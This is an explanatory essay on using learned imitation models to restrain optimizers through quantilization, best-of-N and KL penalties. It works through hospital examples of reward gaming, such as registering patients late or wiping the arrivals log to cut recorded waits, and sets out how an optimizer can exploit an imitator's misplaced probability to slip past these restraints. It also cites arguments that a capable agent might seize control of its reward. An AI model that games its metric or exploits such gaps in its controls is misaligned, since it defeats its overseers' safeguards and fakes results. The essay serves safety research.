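# Testing an imitation model's probabilities on the high-utility actions an optimizer will seek

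## Imitators, quantilizers and the question being asked

An imitation model, or imitator, is a machine-learning model trained on records of what people did to estimate the probability that a person would take each possible action. Some proposals for safer AI use an imitator to restrain an optimizer. The system still ranks actions by a score, but it draws its candidates from the imitator and stays close to the imitator's probabilities, so it mostly does things a person might have done. This restraint depends on the imitator's accuracy, especially for actions that people rarely or never take, about which the training records hold the least information.

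Researchers call the score a utility function, written U. It assigns a number to every action, and its designers know that it leaves out some of what they care about. An agent that always takes the action with the highest U is a maximizer, and maximizers are good at finding these omissions. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) cites a program playing the boat-racing game Coastrunners that drove in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, because that scored better than finishing the race.

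One old remedy is to accept any action whose score passes a threshold, rather than seek the highest score. But extreme plans pass thresholds too, as Taylor et al. (2016) explain in a survey of open problems in AI alignment. A system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty may first consider making as many as physics allows, which meets the requirement.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to limit optimization in a 2016 workshop paper. Her agent, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, here the distribution over actions people would take in the situation. It ranks those actions by U, keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and picks one of them at random.

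### Five actions, worked by hand

Suppose a hospital asks a system to shorten waits in its emergency department. U is the number of minutes an action takes off the average recorded wait, the base probability of an action is the share of hospital managers who would choose it, and q is 0.1. The figures in this example are invented.

| Action | U (minutes) | Base probability | Quantilizer's probability | Ratio of the two |
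|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late registration: log patients only once a doctor is free | 45 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |
| New rota: match shifts to arrival times | 20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Fast lane for minor injuries | 12 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 2.9 |
| Extra triage nurse at busy hours | 5 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| No change | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column comes from adding up base probabilities from the top row down until the total reaches 0.1. Late registration contributes 0.01 and the new rota 0.05, so only 0.04 of the fast lane's 0.14 is needed. Dividing each contribution by 0.1 gives the quantilizer's probabilities. The formal definition in Carey splits the boundary action the same way and allows actions with equal utility to be placed in any order.

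Late registration is the bad action because it shortens the recorded wait without getting anyone to a doctor sooner. A maximizer would choose it every time. The quantilizer chooses it one time in ten and still averages 19.3 minutes of improvement, compared with the managers' 4.6. With q set to 1, the quantilizer reproduces the managers exactly. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions with nonzero base probability.

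### Taylor's bound

No ratio in the last column exceeds 10, which is 1/q. This holds in general. If D(a) is the base probability of action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Actions above the boundary get exactly D(a)/q, the boundary action gets that or less, and everything below gets nothing.

Now let c(a) be whatever harm an action does that U fails to count. Nobody needs to know what c is, provided that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) and summing over all actions gives

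expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D.

So a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most 10 times the expected harm of its base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the institute's announcement of Taylor's result, gives both cases. In the hospital example, if late registration does 100 units of harm and nothing else does any, the managers cause 1 unit on average, the quantilizer 10 and the maximizer 100. If the fast lane does the 100 units of harm instead, the managers cause 14 on average and the quantilizer 40.

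This approach is attractive because safety no longer depends on vetting each action. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who can't tell which apple is rotten can still pick one at random and very likely get a good one.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better against the worst-case hidden cost. An adversary who could choose the hidden cost would put all of it on the action with the largest ratio of the strategy's probability to the base probability, so that ratio determines the strategy's worst case. If the ratio is capped, a strategy gets the most utility by raising the probabilities of the best actions to the cap and dropping the rest, which is quantilization. A corollary in Carey's restatement is that a strategy's worst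 case is unboundedly bad if it gives any probability to an action whose base probability is zero.

One condition of the bound is that hidden harm can't be negative, so no action can have a hidden benefit. Suppose that late registration does 100 units of harm as before, but that making no change has an uncounted benefit of 2 units. The managers then average zero net harm, so the bound is ten times zero, or zero. The quantilizer still averages 10 units of harm because it no longer gets the benefit of making no change. Carey shows that a weaker guarantee holds if hidden benefits are limited. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden harms are limited, only straightforward imitation keeps any guarantee.

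Ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI. If an agent quantilizes afresh at each of ten steps with q = 0.1, each step can make an action up to ten times as likely, so a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

The bound is also relative to the rate at which people cause disasters. If people cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in ten thousand. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the disaster is and whether the one-in-a-million estimate is right.

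### Where the base distribution comes from

In the hospital example the base probabilities were given, but in practice no one can write down the probability of every plan that a manager, an engineer or a trader might follow. Taylor and her co-authors say the main problem with quantilizers is finding a distribution that is safe to sample from and in which a random draw from the top 1% will probably solve the task. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where trusted distributions would come from.

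The usual answer is to learn the distribution from people. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them, and *explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post on the forum LessWrong, proposes asking many people to solve the task and training an AI to generate what they would do. A commenter there says that someone building a quantilizer today would take a language model or other imitator believed to be safe, sample from it to estimate where the top few percent of scores begin, then keep sampling until an action lands in that range.

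A very accurate predictor, given complete information about one manager on one morning, would put nearly all its probability on a single action, leaving a quantilizer almost nothing to choose between. The base distribution therefore has to pool over people and occasions, so "what people would do" depends partly on which people and occasions someone chooses to include.

When an imitation model supplies the base probabilities, the quantilizer's guarantees depend on the model's probability M(a) for each action, and the true human frequency H(a) doesn't enter into them. The quantilizer satisfies Q(a) ≤ M(a)/q, and its expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of sampling from M. Applying these bounds to human behavior requires a further premise, that M doesn't greatly exceed H on harmful actions, which can't be derived from Taylor's theorem. The commenters on *explained simply quantilizers*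 likewise make their recipe conditional on trusting the model to predict the safe distribution correctly. Before reporting experiments with quantilizers in three simple games, Carey warns that the theoretical guarantee may not hold there, because the learner sees only samples from the base distribution and the trained agent only approximates a quantilizer.

When Taylor and her co-authors wrote their survey, it was an open problem how much to trust an imitator. They knew of no work addressing which human-imitation tasks come with a statistical guarantee. One method they discuss trains the imitator to fool a second model, whose task is to tell the imitator's answers from a person's. If the second model can judge grammar but not content, the imitator learns to be grammatical but is not trained to be correct. They also suspected that imitating an engineer working on a new jet engine might require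 a detailed psychological model of the engineer, and be harder than training a system to do the engineering.

The premise matters more than it seems to, because a quantilizer's safety comes from small probabilities. MIRI's examples all depend on them. A system told to cure cancer avoids lowering cancer rates by giving people some other fatal disease, provided that this plan is bizarre under the base distribution. It avoids seizing resources or handing the job over to a maximizer under the same condition. With a learned base distribution, "bizarre" means that the imitator assigned the plan a very low probability, and if no one in the training records tried the plan, that probability is an extrapolation.

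### Best-of-N and KL-regularized optimization

Few systems in use are strictly quantilizers, but two common methods have the same structure. One is best-of-N, which draws N actions from a model and takes the one with the highest utility. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* recommends it as simpler to build than a quantilizer and almost as good. An action can be chosen only if it is among the N draws, so its probability of being chosen is at most N times the probability the model gave it, and the cost argument holds with N in place of 1/q. With ten draws from the hospital managers' distribution, best-of-N chooses late registration 9.6% of the time, close to the quantilizer's 10%.

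KL-regularized optimization doesn't cut anything off. It charges the optimizer for moving away from the model, and the charge is the KL divergence: the logarithm of P(a)/M(a), averaged over actions drawn from the optimizer's own distribution P. The optimizer chooses P to maximize

expected U under P − β × KL(P, M),

where β sets the price. The solution has a simple form, P(a) ∝ M(a) · exp(U(a)/β). Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of fitting chatbots to people's preferences, commonly includes a penalty of this kind.

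A quantilizer uses only the ranking of actions, so it makes no difference whether an outlier such as late registration scores 45 minutes or 4,500. Under a KL penalty, the size of the score also matters. With β = 10, the optimizer averages 20.5 minutes of improvement, about as much as the quantilizer, but it chooses late registration 33% of the time. With β = 5, it does so 94% of the time. The penalty limits the average log-ratio but sets no fixed cap on the log-ratio of any single action.

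Taylor proposed a family of methods between imitation and maximization. The agent maximizes its score minus a penalty on the Rényi divergence, which measures the distance between two distributions and has an adjustable order α. At α = 1, the penalty is the KL divergence. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, and the best response to that penalty is a quantilizer.

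### One part in a thousand

The simplest example of the difficulty, again with invented numbers, adds a sixth action to the hospital's list. The action is to wipe the arrivals log every night, which brings the recorded wait to zero. No manager ever does this, but the imitator, which is otherwise excellent, gives it a probability of 0.001. The action also has the highest utility of any on the list.

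A quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps the top hundredth of the imitator's probability. Wiping the log accounts for 0.001 of that 0.01, so the quantilizer wipes it 10% of the time, compared with 9.5% for best-of-100. Taylor's inequality holds relative to the imitator, since 10% is 100 times the imitator's 0.001, but it fails relative to people, who never wipe the log, because 100 times zero is still zero. As the corollary above states, when a strategy gives probability to an action that the true base distribution excludes, the worst case can be arbitrarily bad.

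Suppose instead that the imitator had misplaced the same 0.001 of probability on repainting the waiting room, another thing no manager would do about waits, with a utility of zero. The quantilizer would never pick it, so this mistake would be harmless, while the first one determines a tenth of the system's actions. Yet the two mistakes look identical on held-out data (human decisions kept back from training). Each takes 0.001 of the probability away from the things people really do, which raises the imitator's excess loss (the part of its average prediction error that a perfect imitator would avoid) by about 0.001 in natural-log units.

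Watching the imitator in ordinary use wouldn't reveal much either, because when sampled without any optimization it would wipe the log only about once in a thousand decisions. *Embedded Agency* describes a similar pattern in proxies that break down under selection, where problems caused by a system's own optimization don't appear until that optimization is powerful enough.

There are two ways to check an imitator before building an optimizer on it. The first is to score its predictions on held-out human decisions, which measures its average fidelity. The second is to search for the high-utility actions the optimizer would favour and check whether the imitator gives each one more probability than people do. The first is standard and takes little effort. The question is whether it can ever be enough, or whether the imitator has to be tested on those high-utility actions.

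## What accuracy the optimizer needs and what a held-out score can certify

MIRI cautioned in announcing Taylor's result that quantilization depends strongly on how its designers specify the base distribution. When an imitator supplies that distribution, a short calculation shows how strongly. As before, H is the human frequency of an action, M the imitator's probability for it and c its hidden harm. Suppose that M(a) is at most r times H(a) for every harmful action. Then

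expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × Σ M(a)·c(a) ≤ (r/q) × Σ H(a)·c(a).

The first step applies Taylor's bound with the imitator as the base distribution, and the second uses the limit on overweighting. The quantilizer therefore causes at most r/q times the harm that people cause. If the imitator in the hospital example gives late registration a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01, r is 2, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 registers patients late 20% of the time. It causes 20 units of harm on average, compared with 10 for a quantilizer with a perfect imitator and 1 for the managers.

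This requirement is one-sided. An imitator can underweight harmful actions and overweight harmless ones by any amount without breaking the bound. Errors on actions below the quantilizer's cut-off, such as repainting the waiting room, don't matter. The errors that matter are those that give too much probability to actions that are both harmful and high in utility. Nobody can list these actions in advance, because c is whatever U leaves out.

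A guarantee against unknown harms has to limit the largest ratio, r, and not just the average error, because the adversary in Taylor's optimality proof would put all the harm on whichever action the imitator overweights most. Limits on the largest ratio can also be multiplied together. If Q is at most 1/q times M, and M is at most r times H, then Q is at most r/q times H. Limits on average log-ratios, such as the KL divergence, don't combine in this way.

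### Things people never do

No hospital manager wipes the arrivals log, so H is zero for that action, and any positive probability from the imitator makes the ratio infinite. Language models normally give every string of words a positive probability, so an imitator built from one has no finite r for actions like this. The limit has to apply to the total probability of the behaviour instead.

Let B be a set of actions that people never take, and let M(B) be the probability the imitator gives it. The quantilizer picks an action in B with probability at most M(B)/q. If the designers will accept a probability t of such a pick, they need M(B) ≤ t × q. For q = 0.01 and t = 1%, the imitator can give B at most 0.0001, a tenth of what the imitator in the earlier example gave to wiping the log. A 1% tolerance is also high for a system that acts often, because a 1% chance per decision makes the chance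 of at least one such action in a hundred independent decisions 63%.

The relevant probability is a behaviour's total across all its forms. A script that wipes the log could have thousands of versions, each with a minute probability, and the optimizer could use any of them. But a group that is too broad can hide an error. Suppose one manager in a hundred corrects entries in the log and none wipes it, while the imitator gives 0.009 to correcting it and 0.001 to wiping it. The overweighting ratio for the broad behaviour "edits the log" is then exactly 1, even though the imitator overweights wiping.

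The two limits fit together in one bound. Put into B every action that people never take, along with every action that the imitator overweights by more than r, and let C be the greatest harm any action can do. Then

expected cost under Q ≤ (r/q) × (expected human cost) + C × M(B)/q.

The second term doesn't shrink when people are careful, so if C is very large, M(B) has to be correspondingly small.

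### The best case for held-out loss

Held-out log-loss is the average of −ln M(a) over the held-out human actions. With enough data, it settles at

held-out loss = human entropy + KL(H, M).

Entropy measures how unpredictable people are, and the second term is the excess loss, e. Both are in nats, the units of the natural logarithm.

A small enough e does give a guarantee. If people never choose anything in B, then all the actions they do choose have to share the remaining 1 − M(B) of the imitator's probability. Even if the imitator divides that remainder perfectly, every human action gets only 1 − M(B) times its proper probability, which costs −ln(1 − M(B)) on each. Any other error adds to the loss. So e ≥ −ln(1 − M(B)), which rearranges to

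M(B) ≤ 1 − exp(−e).

For small e the right-hand side is close to e, so a quantilizer picks B with probability at most about e/q, and best-of-N picks it with probability at most about N × e. The result is strong in one respect, because nobody has to name B and a single number covers every behaviour that people never engage in, including those no tester has thought of.

The trouble is that e must be very small. With q = 0.01 and a 1% tolerance, it can be at most 0.0001 nats over the whole action. Language models produce an action as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). If the action is 500 tokens long, the allowance is 0.0000002 nats per token.

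*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows that a model can score well on held-out data even when nearly all its samples are noise. Its example, which follows an argument by van den Oord and Dambre, mixes an excellent model of images with a noise model, so that 99% of the samples are noise. The mixture still gives every real image at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model gives it, so its loss for each image is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, higher. Differences between models of small 32-by-32-pixel images can run to thousands of nats. Over a 500-token action, 4.61 nats is about 0.009 nats per token, so an imitator could behave in a way no person would 99 times out of 100 and score only that much worse per token than a perfect one.

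Rare human behaviour needs similar precision. Say that people take the actions in some set with a small frequency h, and the imitator gives the set r times as much. Lumping actions together can't increase a KL divergence, so the excess loss is at least that of a model predicting only whether an action falls in the set. For small h this is about

h × (r − 1 − ln r).

For a one-in-a-million disaster that the imitator overweights tenfold, the expression comes to 0.0000067 nats. Any imitator with a larger excess loss could be making this error. Ruling out a doubling would require an excess loss below 0.0000003 nats.

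These figures all assume a quantilizer or best-of-N. They don't apply to a KL penalty, because it doesn't cap the ratio for any single action. Suppose M(B) is 0.0001 and the actions in B have utility 10β above all other actions, where β is the penalty's coefficient. The optimizer multiplies the odds of B by exp(10), about 22,000, and picks an action in B 69% of the time. An excess loss that was low enough for the quantilizer is useless here unless the range of U is also limited.

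### Reading off the excess loss

Held-out loss is the sum of human entropy and the imitator's excess loss, e, but testers can measure only the total. If an imitator loses 500 nats per action, people may be that unpredictable, or the imitator may be missing something. To certify that e is small, a tester would need a high-confidence lower bound on human entropy to subtract from the measured loss.

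McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that such figures can't be large if the method estimates entropy from how often items repeat in a sample and has to work for any distribution. With N samples, a lower bound from such a method will almost never exceed ln(2kN²), where k is a constant that sets how rare the exceptions are. The proof builds a second distribution by keeping the kN² most probable items and replacing all the rarer ones with another kN² items that are equally likely. A sample of N from either distribution will very probably contain no repeats among the rare items, so the pattern of repeats can't be used to tell the two apart. But the second distribution has at most 2kN² items, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²), and a lower bound that is valid for both distributions can't be higher than that.

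The result was about mutual information, a measure of how much two variables reveal about each other, but it applies directly to imitators. With a million recorded human actions and k set to 100, the certified entropy is at most about 33 nats. If the actions are 500 tokens long and people's choices carry 1 nat per token, the true entropy is 500 nats. Even with a perfect imitator, the tester could then certify only that the excess loss is below about 467 nats, while the target was 0.0001 nats. A trillion recordings would raise the maximum certified entropy to 61 nats.

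The theorem applies only to methods that assume nothing about the distribution. Someone who assumes that human behaviour belongs to a known family of models could certify much more. But the safety case would then depend on that assumption holding for rare and unseen actions, where the records contain the least data.

Even if somebody knew the human entropy, sampling error would still be a problem. If the loss varies across actions with a standard deviation of 20 nats (an invented but plausible figure for long texts), estimating its average with a standard error of 0.0001 nats takes 40 billion held-out actions.

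Long actions add a further difficulty because errors on individual tokens add up. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that no fitting method can avoid this accumulation for a family of sequence models with one adjustable parameter. For any method, some member of the family leaves an excess loss of at least T/(4n) with probability at least one in four, where T is the number of tokens and n the number of training examples. Even with only one parameter to fit, this lower bound for 500 tokens does not fall to 0.0001 until there are 1.25 million demonstrations.

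Held-out loss is useful for comparing imitators. When both are scored on the same human actions, the entropy cancels out, so the difference in loss is the difference in e. But the more dangerous model can have the lower loss. For example, suppose imitator X has an excess loss of 0.5 nats, all of it from blurring together things that people do, and gives B no probability. Imitator Y has an excess loss of 0.3 nats, of which 0.105 comes from giving B a probability of 0.1. Y has the better held-out score, but if B ranks highest in utility, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 built on Y will pick from B every time.

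By contrast, checking the imitator takes no human data once someone has named B and can recognize it. If about 30,000 draws from the imitator include no instance of B, they support M(B) < 0.0001 with 95% confidence.

### Where the misplaced probability goes

The training objective is one reason to expect real imitators to put probability on things people never do, though nothing so far shows that they do. Most imitators learn by minimizing log-loss, which grows without limit as the probability of a real example approaches zero. Giving probability to something absent from the data raises the loss only by leaving less probability for the real examples. Theis and colleagues illustrated this by fitting a single bell curve to data that came from several separate clusters. The log-loss fit covered all of the data, and so put much of its probability in regions with none. Two other measures of fit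 produced a curve that matched one cluster well and ignored other parts of the data.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, made a related argument for language models. They divided plausible strings into valid ones and errors, and assumed that the training data contained no errors at all. They then used the model as a classifier. The classifier's test set is half valid strings and half randomly chosen errors, and it calls a string valid if the model's probability for it exceeds one divided by the number of possible errors. They proved that

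probability of errors ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid strings ÷ errors) − δ,

where δ measures how far the model's total probability for the strings it calls valid is from their true total. They argue that ordinary training keeps δ small. Birthdays are their standard example, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If a person's birthday isn't in the training data, the classifier can do little better than chance, and nearly all the probability the model gives to dates for that person goes to wrong ones.

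For an imitator, "valid" can mean "something a person would do", which makes B the set of errors. The assumption of clean data then holds, because people never do the things in B. This result therefore gives a lower bound on M(B), in addition to the upper bound given by e. The lower bound is well above zero wherever human behaviour follows no pattern that the model can learn.

Kalai and colleagues also point out that language models avoid many kinds of error, such as misspellings, because the pattern is easy to learn. Wiping a hospital's records may be as easy to tell from ordinary management as a misspelling is from a word, in which case a good imitator could give it almost no probability. The behaviours to worry about are those that resemble human ones but differ in some detail that the training data doesn't settle. The theorem also doesn't account for utility. It bounds the total probability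 of all errors, and most of them might not be errors an optimizer would seek.

The direct way to see where the probability goes is to train a model on data from a source whose true probabilities are known. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, did this with models that are now old and small. They trained GPT2-medium, a version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, on 1.5 million sentences from the web. They then treated the sentences it generated as an artificial language, in which they could compute the exact probability of any string.

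Next they trained GPT-2 models of different sizes and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, from scratch on a million sequences from this language. They compared each model's probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 new sequences. The models gave most of these too little probability, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sequences. But on sequences from the training set, GPT2-medium had recovered the true probabilities almost perfectly by about the fifth pass through the data. The error on longer sequences was also larger than the average error per token multiplied by the sequence's length.

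Part of this result was inevitable, because the average log-ratio between a model's probability and the true one, over sequences from the true source, can't be positive. It equals minus the KL divergence. The experiment measured how large the shortfall was and how it depended on a sequence's rarity. When LeBrun and colleagues trained models on 30 million sequences, drawing a fresh half-million for each of 60 rounds, the errors shrank at first and then levelled off without disappearing.

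Since a model's probabilities add up to one, any probability that real sentences lose must go elsewhere. The models did not overestimate common sentences, so the researchers made 15 million damaged sequences by applying 30 successive random edits to each test sentence. Each edit swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced a token. The model's estimates were about right after a few edits, but after more edits it gave the sequences too much probability. It also overestimated most strings of random tokens. The standard summary score, perplexity, is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it did not reveal these errors. For GPT2-medium, it was 25.4 after the smaller training run and 21.6 after the larger one. The lower score is an improvement, but it doesn't show which sequences the model still gets wrong.

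For a quantilizer, this is suggestive evidence at best. LeBrun and colleagues reported ratios, and a string of random tokens can have a very high ratio while its total probability stays negligible. Such strings also tend to have low utility, so an optimizer would seldom choose them. LeBrun and colleagues acknowledged that their artificial language was probably less structured than a natural one, although they had some reason to think this made it easier to learn. Their models were hundreds of times smaller than current ones, so the magnitudes are a poor guide to how a current imitator would behave. The design remains more useful than the numbers, because a tester who replaces people with a known model can measure overweighting exactly.

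### The coverage profile and its mirror image

Chen and colleagues proposed a statistic that separates large errors from small ones, which an average can't do. For a model M and a threshold N, the coverage profile is

Cov_N = the probability, over actions drawn from H, that H(a)/M(a) is at least N.

If Cov_10 is 0.05, then 5% of what people do consists of actions whose probability the model understates by at least a factor of ten. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of human to model probability, while the profile gives the ratio's whole distribution. For N above 2.72, Cov_N can't exceed KL(H, M)/(ln N − 1), but this limit is often very loose.

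An imitation model that gives good answers too little probability makes the optimizer less useful. Best-of-N can return a good answer only if the model produces one within N tries, so if the model produces good answers 1,000 times too rarely, most small samples will contain none. The forum post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of a Sudoku that a person and an AI can both solve. If the AI can't solve it the way a person would, its imitation of the person will usually fail, and a quantilizer built on that imitation will have the same problem.

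In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style model to find paths through networks of numbered points. Each network had eight intermediate layers of four points. In six of those layers only one point led onward, and in the other two there was a choice between an even-numbered and an odd-numbered point. That left four valid paths, and the demonstrator always chose among them by a rule about odd and even numbers. It followed one rule in 90% of the networks and the opposite rule in the other 10%. Each network contained a clue to which rule applied, but it was too complicated for the model to learn in the training available.

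During this training, the KL divergence fell steadily, while coverage improved at first and then got worse as the model improved on the common kind of network at the expense of the rare kind. For large N, the coverage profile predicted the chance of finding the demonstrator's path within N tries better than the KL divergence did.

A simplified version of the task, with invented models, shows how this can happen. Suppose a model can't distinguish the two kinds of network. Early in training, it splits its probability evenly between the paths the two rules give. Later, it learns the 90:10 proportion.

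| Model | KL divergence (nats) | Cov_5 | Probability on paths the demonstrator would not take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.69 | 0 | 50% |
| 90:10 split | 0.33 | 10% | 18% |

The even split always gives the right path at least half the probability it should have. In a tenth of cases, the 90:10 split gives it only a tenth of that probability, so its coverage is worse even though its KL divergence is lower.

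The last column is the one that matters for a quantilizer's safety, and it moves in the opposite direction from coverage. The coverage profile measures underweighting, which is when the model gives too little probability to actions drawn from people. The error at issue here is overweighting, when the model gives an action too much. An imitator that puts 0.001 on wiping the arrivals log and is otherwise perfect makes every human action rarer by a factor of only 1.001, so its coverage is flawless at any threshold above that.

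Reversing the definition gives a statistic that would detect the error: the probability, over actions drawn from M, that M(a)/H(a) is at least r. This is essentially the M(B) in the combined cost bound above. But the most encouraging theorem of Chen and colleagues, that training on log-loss can produce good coverage even when the KL divergence is large and that the guarantee needn't deteriorate as sequences get longer, doesn't carry over to this statistic. Their proof relies on the fact that if a model badly underweights human actions, some of those actions will appear in the training data and the model will lose at least ln N on each, so it can't be the best fit. If a model instead overweights something people never do, the data will contain no instances of it, and the only penalty is the −ln(1 − M(B)) from before.

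Nobody can compute either profile from a set of human records. Chen and colleagues stress that estimating the KL divergence or the coverage profile generally requires the true density, which is the probability with which the source produces each action. They note an exception for distillation, where one model learns from another and the teacher's probabilities are available, unlike a human demonstrator's. To choose among several trained models, they suggest a tournament. For each candidate, it counts how often each rival gives a held-out human action at least N times the probability that the candidate does, and it picks the candidate whose highest count is lowest. The tournament doesn't need the true density, but like the coverage profile it uses only actions that people took. To estimate the reversed statistic, a tester has to draw actions from the imitator or the optimizer and then find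 out how often people would take them, which requires a great many observations when the behaviour is rare.

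## What optimizers have found in learned imitators

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues trained an optimizer against a learned imitator. RL is reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it, and "don't do anything I wouldn't do" is the rule that a KL penalty is supposed to enforce. Cohen and colleagues argue that the rule fails when the penalty measures distance from an imitator instead of from the people it imitates. They offer a theorem about an idealized imitator and an experiment on a real one, but the experiment supports the theorem less than it first appears to.

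### Close to the imitator, far from the human

Their opening example has two actions. The human never takes the second, but the imitator gives it a small probability, ε/2. The divergence KL(H, M) is −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε, so the imitator is good by the usual measure. If the optimizer's distribution P copies the imitator, KL(P, M) is zero, but KL(P, H) is infinite because P gives positive probability to an action the human never takes.

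The designers want KL(P, H) to be small. Training makes KL(H, M) small and the penalty keeps KL(P, M) small, but together these don't guarantee a small KL(P, H).

This optimizer takes the second action only as often as the imitator would, so the infinity is less serious than it sounds. A more useful question is what an optimizer can do within a given KL budget. Making a behaviour certain requires −ln M(S) nats, where M(S) is the imitator's total probability for that behaviour. The imitator gives wiping the arrivals log a probability of 0.001, so making it certain would take 6.9 nats. With a budget of 10 nats, an optimizer can make certain any behaviour to which the imitator gives a probability of at least e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000.

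Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. An optimizer under that limit adds probability only to actions with the highest expected utility, even if the base distribution is perfect. In the hospital example, a limit of 0.1 would let it raise late registration from 1% to 11%. A KL limit at least keeps an action's probability at zero if the base distribution gives it zero, but learned imitators rarely give an action zero probability.

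### Why an ideal imitator can't rule out optimization

The theorem concerns an imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that no computer can run exactly. The method assigns a prior weight to every program that could be generating the sequence of actions and observations, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. It then shifts weight towards the programs that predict the sequence well.

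Suppose such an imitator has been trained on years of hospital managers' actions, with no day in the record bringing more than 1,000 patients. One program in the mixture predicts that managers will keep behaving as they always have. Another makes identical predictions until the first day with more than 1,000 patients, then predicts whatever actions most reduce the recorded wait. The second program has less weight because it is longer, but the data haven't changed the ratio between their weights, since both programs made the same predictions for every day in the record.

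The proof applies this construction to every program in the mixture. Let E be the unprecedented event, and let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies x. The modified program needs a definition of E, a definition of U, a number s that tells its search how good a policy must be before it can stop, and some fixed code of length d. Its extra length is therefore at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(s) + d.

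Programs that switch to optimizing U once E happens then have at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the optimizing policy gives it, so the KL divergence of that policy from the imitator is at most Δ bits (about 0.69Δ nats). The policy's utility can be arbitrarily close to the maximum, although getting closer may make s harder to specify.

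The bound doesn't depend on the managers' character. Switching would use the same amount of the budget even if they would never falsify a wait, however busy the day. A patient agent can also imitate them until E occurs and still have nearly all of its budget left.

The theorem shows that near-optimal behaviour need diverge only slightly from the imitation model. Cohen and colleagues take the separate premise that this behaviour is dangerous from earlier arguments that a very capable agent could get the most reward by taking control of the process that issues it.

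The theorem's practical importance depends on the size of Δ. Cohen and colleagues call d small and describe it as the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements, but they give no figure. In any ordinary programming language, that code would take at least hundreds of bits. If it took 300, for example, the imitator's guaranteed probability for the switch would be 2^−300. A quantilizer making one decision with q = 0.01 could multiply that by at most 100, so the theorem gives no reason to worry about it. But if it quantilizes afresh at every step, the ratios multiply, as MIRI warned, and after about 45 decisions the combined ratio can reach 2^300.

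A KL budget adds up in the same way. The theorem concerns the total KL divergence over the agent's lifetime, which can be large even when the limit per token looks strict. An allowance of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10,000 nats over a million tokens, or about 14,400 bits, which is enough to encode a program of 1,800 bytes.

### More data, and real networks

More data on what people do reduces the problem, because an event then has to be more unusual to be unprecedented, which raises K(E). But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. To illustrate, they compare the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing in your second month of life.

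The proof uses a simple event, which is that the step count has reached some number T. This may happen long after someone has switched the agent off, but a similar argument works over shorter periods. There is always a power of two between step t and step 2t, and describing it takes little more than describing its exponent. After a billion steps the exponent is 30, and after a billion billion it is 60. Squaring the amount of data therefore adds only a bit or two to the description of the simplest event available.

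The theorem's main assumption is that the imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which keeps some weight on every program because of its prior, not because of the human data. A neural network that gave the switching programs no weight would fit human records slightly better, since people never make the switch. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction models extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure here should make people wary of systems that become more careful and open-minded. That is a reason for concern about future imitators, but it doesn't show what a particular network has learned.

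Two papers from 2026 examine learned predictors that only approximate the ideal one. If the ideal predictor gives an environment prior weight w, its total error there is at most of order log(1/w). *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that an approximation with an average excess loss of η can add an error of order η/w, so a weight of one in a million can magnify a small average error a million times. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, extends the analysis to agents that plan with the predictor. Even zero excess loss does not constrain predictions in situations that never arose in training, and a planner tends to choose situations where its model is too optimistic. This is a second source of error alongside overweighting, because Suwandi's predictor forecasts how the environment will respond rather than what a person would do. A system that imitates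 people and also predicts the consequences of its actions could make both errors.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proves that its agent's optimizing policy doesn't trigger a simple unprecedented event before a trusted mentor has.

### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues experimented with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model that they describe as nearly state of the art at the time. They used the version trained only to predict text. They set up a written conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and an RL agent wrote the teacher's by adjusting Mixtral's probabilities for each token. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

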